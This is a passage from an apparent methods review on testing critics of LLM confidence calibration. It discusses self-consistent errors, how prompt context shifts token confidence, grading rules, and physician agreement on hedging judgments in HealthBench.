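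Finally, the researcher should repeat the identical prompt several times. If the verdict changes in 10% of repetitions, a 10% change rate after rewording the response can't be attributed to the rewording. But repetition can't show that the verdicts are accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. The three scores were identical for 97.3% of responses with the Llama judge and 92.3% with the Qwen judge. Yet the judges' scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average ratings of nine people, who agreed closely among themselves. The Llama judge's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

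### What repeated sampling cannot settle

A student sometimes makes the same error every time it answers a question. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model's most likely response is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common in larger models, while other errors were much rarer.

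Methods that look for disagreement between samples miss self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer each time. For Llama 3.1 8B on school science questions, one such method had an AUROC of 0.88 when the wrong answers varied and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when they were self-consistent. A different model can sometimes help. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

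Self-consistent errors also make the test of a critic less informative. When the student always gives the same answer to a question, its success rate equals the outcome of any single attempt, so only questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong can distinguish a critic that tracks calibration from one that grades the outcome.

Such questions may be harder to find for students that reason at length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Reasoning also shrank the set of problems where differences between answers could affect the result by a factor of 2.7. A researcher testing a critic on a reasoning student should expect to discard many questions before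 finding 200 useful ones.

Sampling also measures how often the student answers a question correctly, whereas the student usually states its confidence in one particular answer. Suppose the correct answer is yes. In 60 of 100 attempts the student answers "yes" with 90% confidence, and in the other 40 it answers "no" with 50%. Its success rate is 60%, so the 90% gets the label "too high" and the 50% gets "appropriate". But the student was more confident when it was right, and lowering its 90% to 60% would discard most of that information.

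Yang and colleagues avoid this mismatch by asking their models how likely they are to answer the question correctly, instead of how likely a given answer is to be right. Zong and colleagues' uncertainty prompt also concerns the question as a whole, and is closer than their confidence prompt to what repeated sampling measures. For confidence in a particular answer, the researcher can first check whether the stated confidence changes with the answer. If it does, a group of similar questions provides a better label, as in Luo and colleagues' method.

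### How the measurement affects the result

The same answers can look underconfident or overconfident depending on how a researcher measures confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested all 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer. They then calculated *token confidence*, an average of the probabilities that the model assigned to the pieces of text in its answer. In one condition, the preceding text was little more than the question. In another, it was the prompt that originally produced the answer, which also asked for a stated confidence.

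| Token confidence | After the bare question | After the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average level | 14.9% | 73.2% |
| Combinations where it was below accuracy | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Average ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| Average AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 |

Average ECE was almost the same in the two conditions, but the error reversed direction. A critic grading the token confidence of these answers should mostly have returned "too low" in the first condition and "too high" in the second. The preceding text also changed whether stated or token confidence had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations.

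This affects a test of a text-only critic if a researcher uses token confidence in place of the success rate because it is easier to measure. Another result from Kim and Kang applies to stated confidence too. When they required answers to match the reference exactly, instead of accepting answers that contained it or were contained in it, accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 points across 15 combinations. With a margin of 10 points, a fall of that size could change many labels from "appropriate" to "too high" even though the student's text stayed the same.

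They also gave the models answers and had them state their confidence in each. On trivia questions, confidence differed by 11.4 points between two accepted forms of a correct answer. Correct answers received 5.6 points more than plausible wrong ones on average, and in 22% of pairs the correct answer received less. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite related evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by a user. A researcher should therefore record the stated confidence in the same response as the answer, use the prompt intended for practice, and apply the same marking rule to every attempt.

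### Physicians' judgments of hedging

A simple program can't determine the success rate for long, open-ended answers, so the obvious alternative is to have human experts judge them. The nearest existing check of this kind is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Physicians judged whether models' responses met written criteria, some of which concern hedging. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case.

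The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases and in 19.2% of those about hedging, the lowest rate among seven groups of criteria. The highest was 30.0%, for whether a response sought missing context. Much of the agreement could be due to chance. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time overall, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree in 65% of cases. The overall agreement of 77.5% therefore corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36, if we treat every case as having two raters and pool all the criteria. Disagreement on hedging could be lower because those judgments are clearer, or just because one of the two marks is especially common.

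OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as the physicians agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. Its macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to its performance on met and unmet criteria, was 0.709. These figures cover all kinds of criteria, so they don't measure how well GPT-4.1 judges hedging. The physicians also judged whether the hedging was suitable without measuring how often the model was right, so a grader could match them perfectly and still fail to track calibration.

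HealthBench suggests how to get more consistent labels from experts. The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when there was no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Physicians asked to grade a model's confidence should therefore have all the relevant facts of the case, though this wouldn't remove most disputes, because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.
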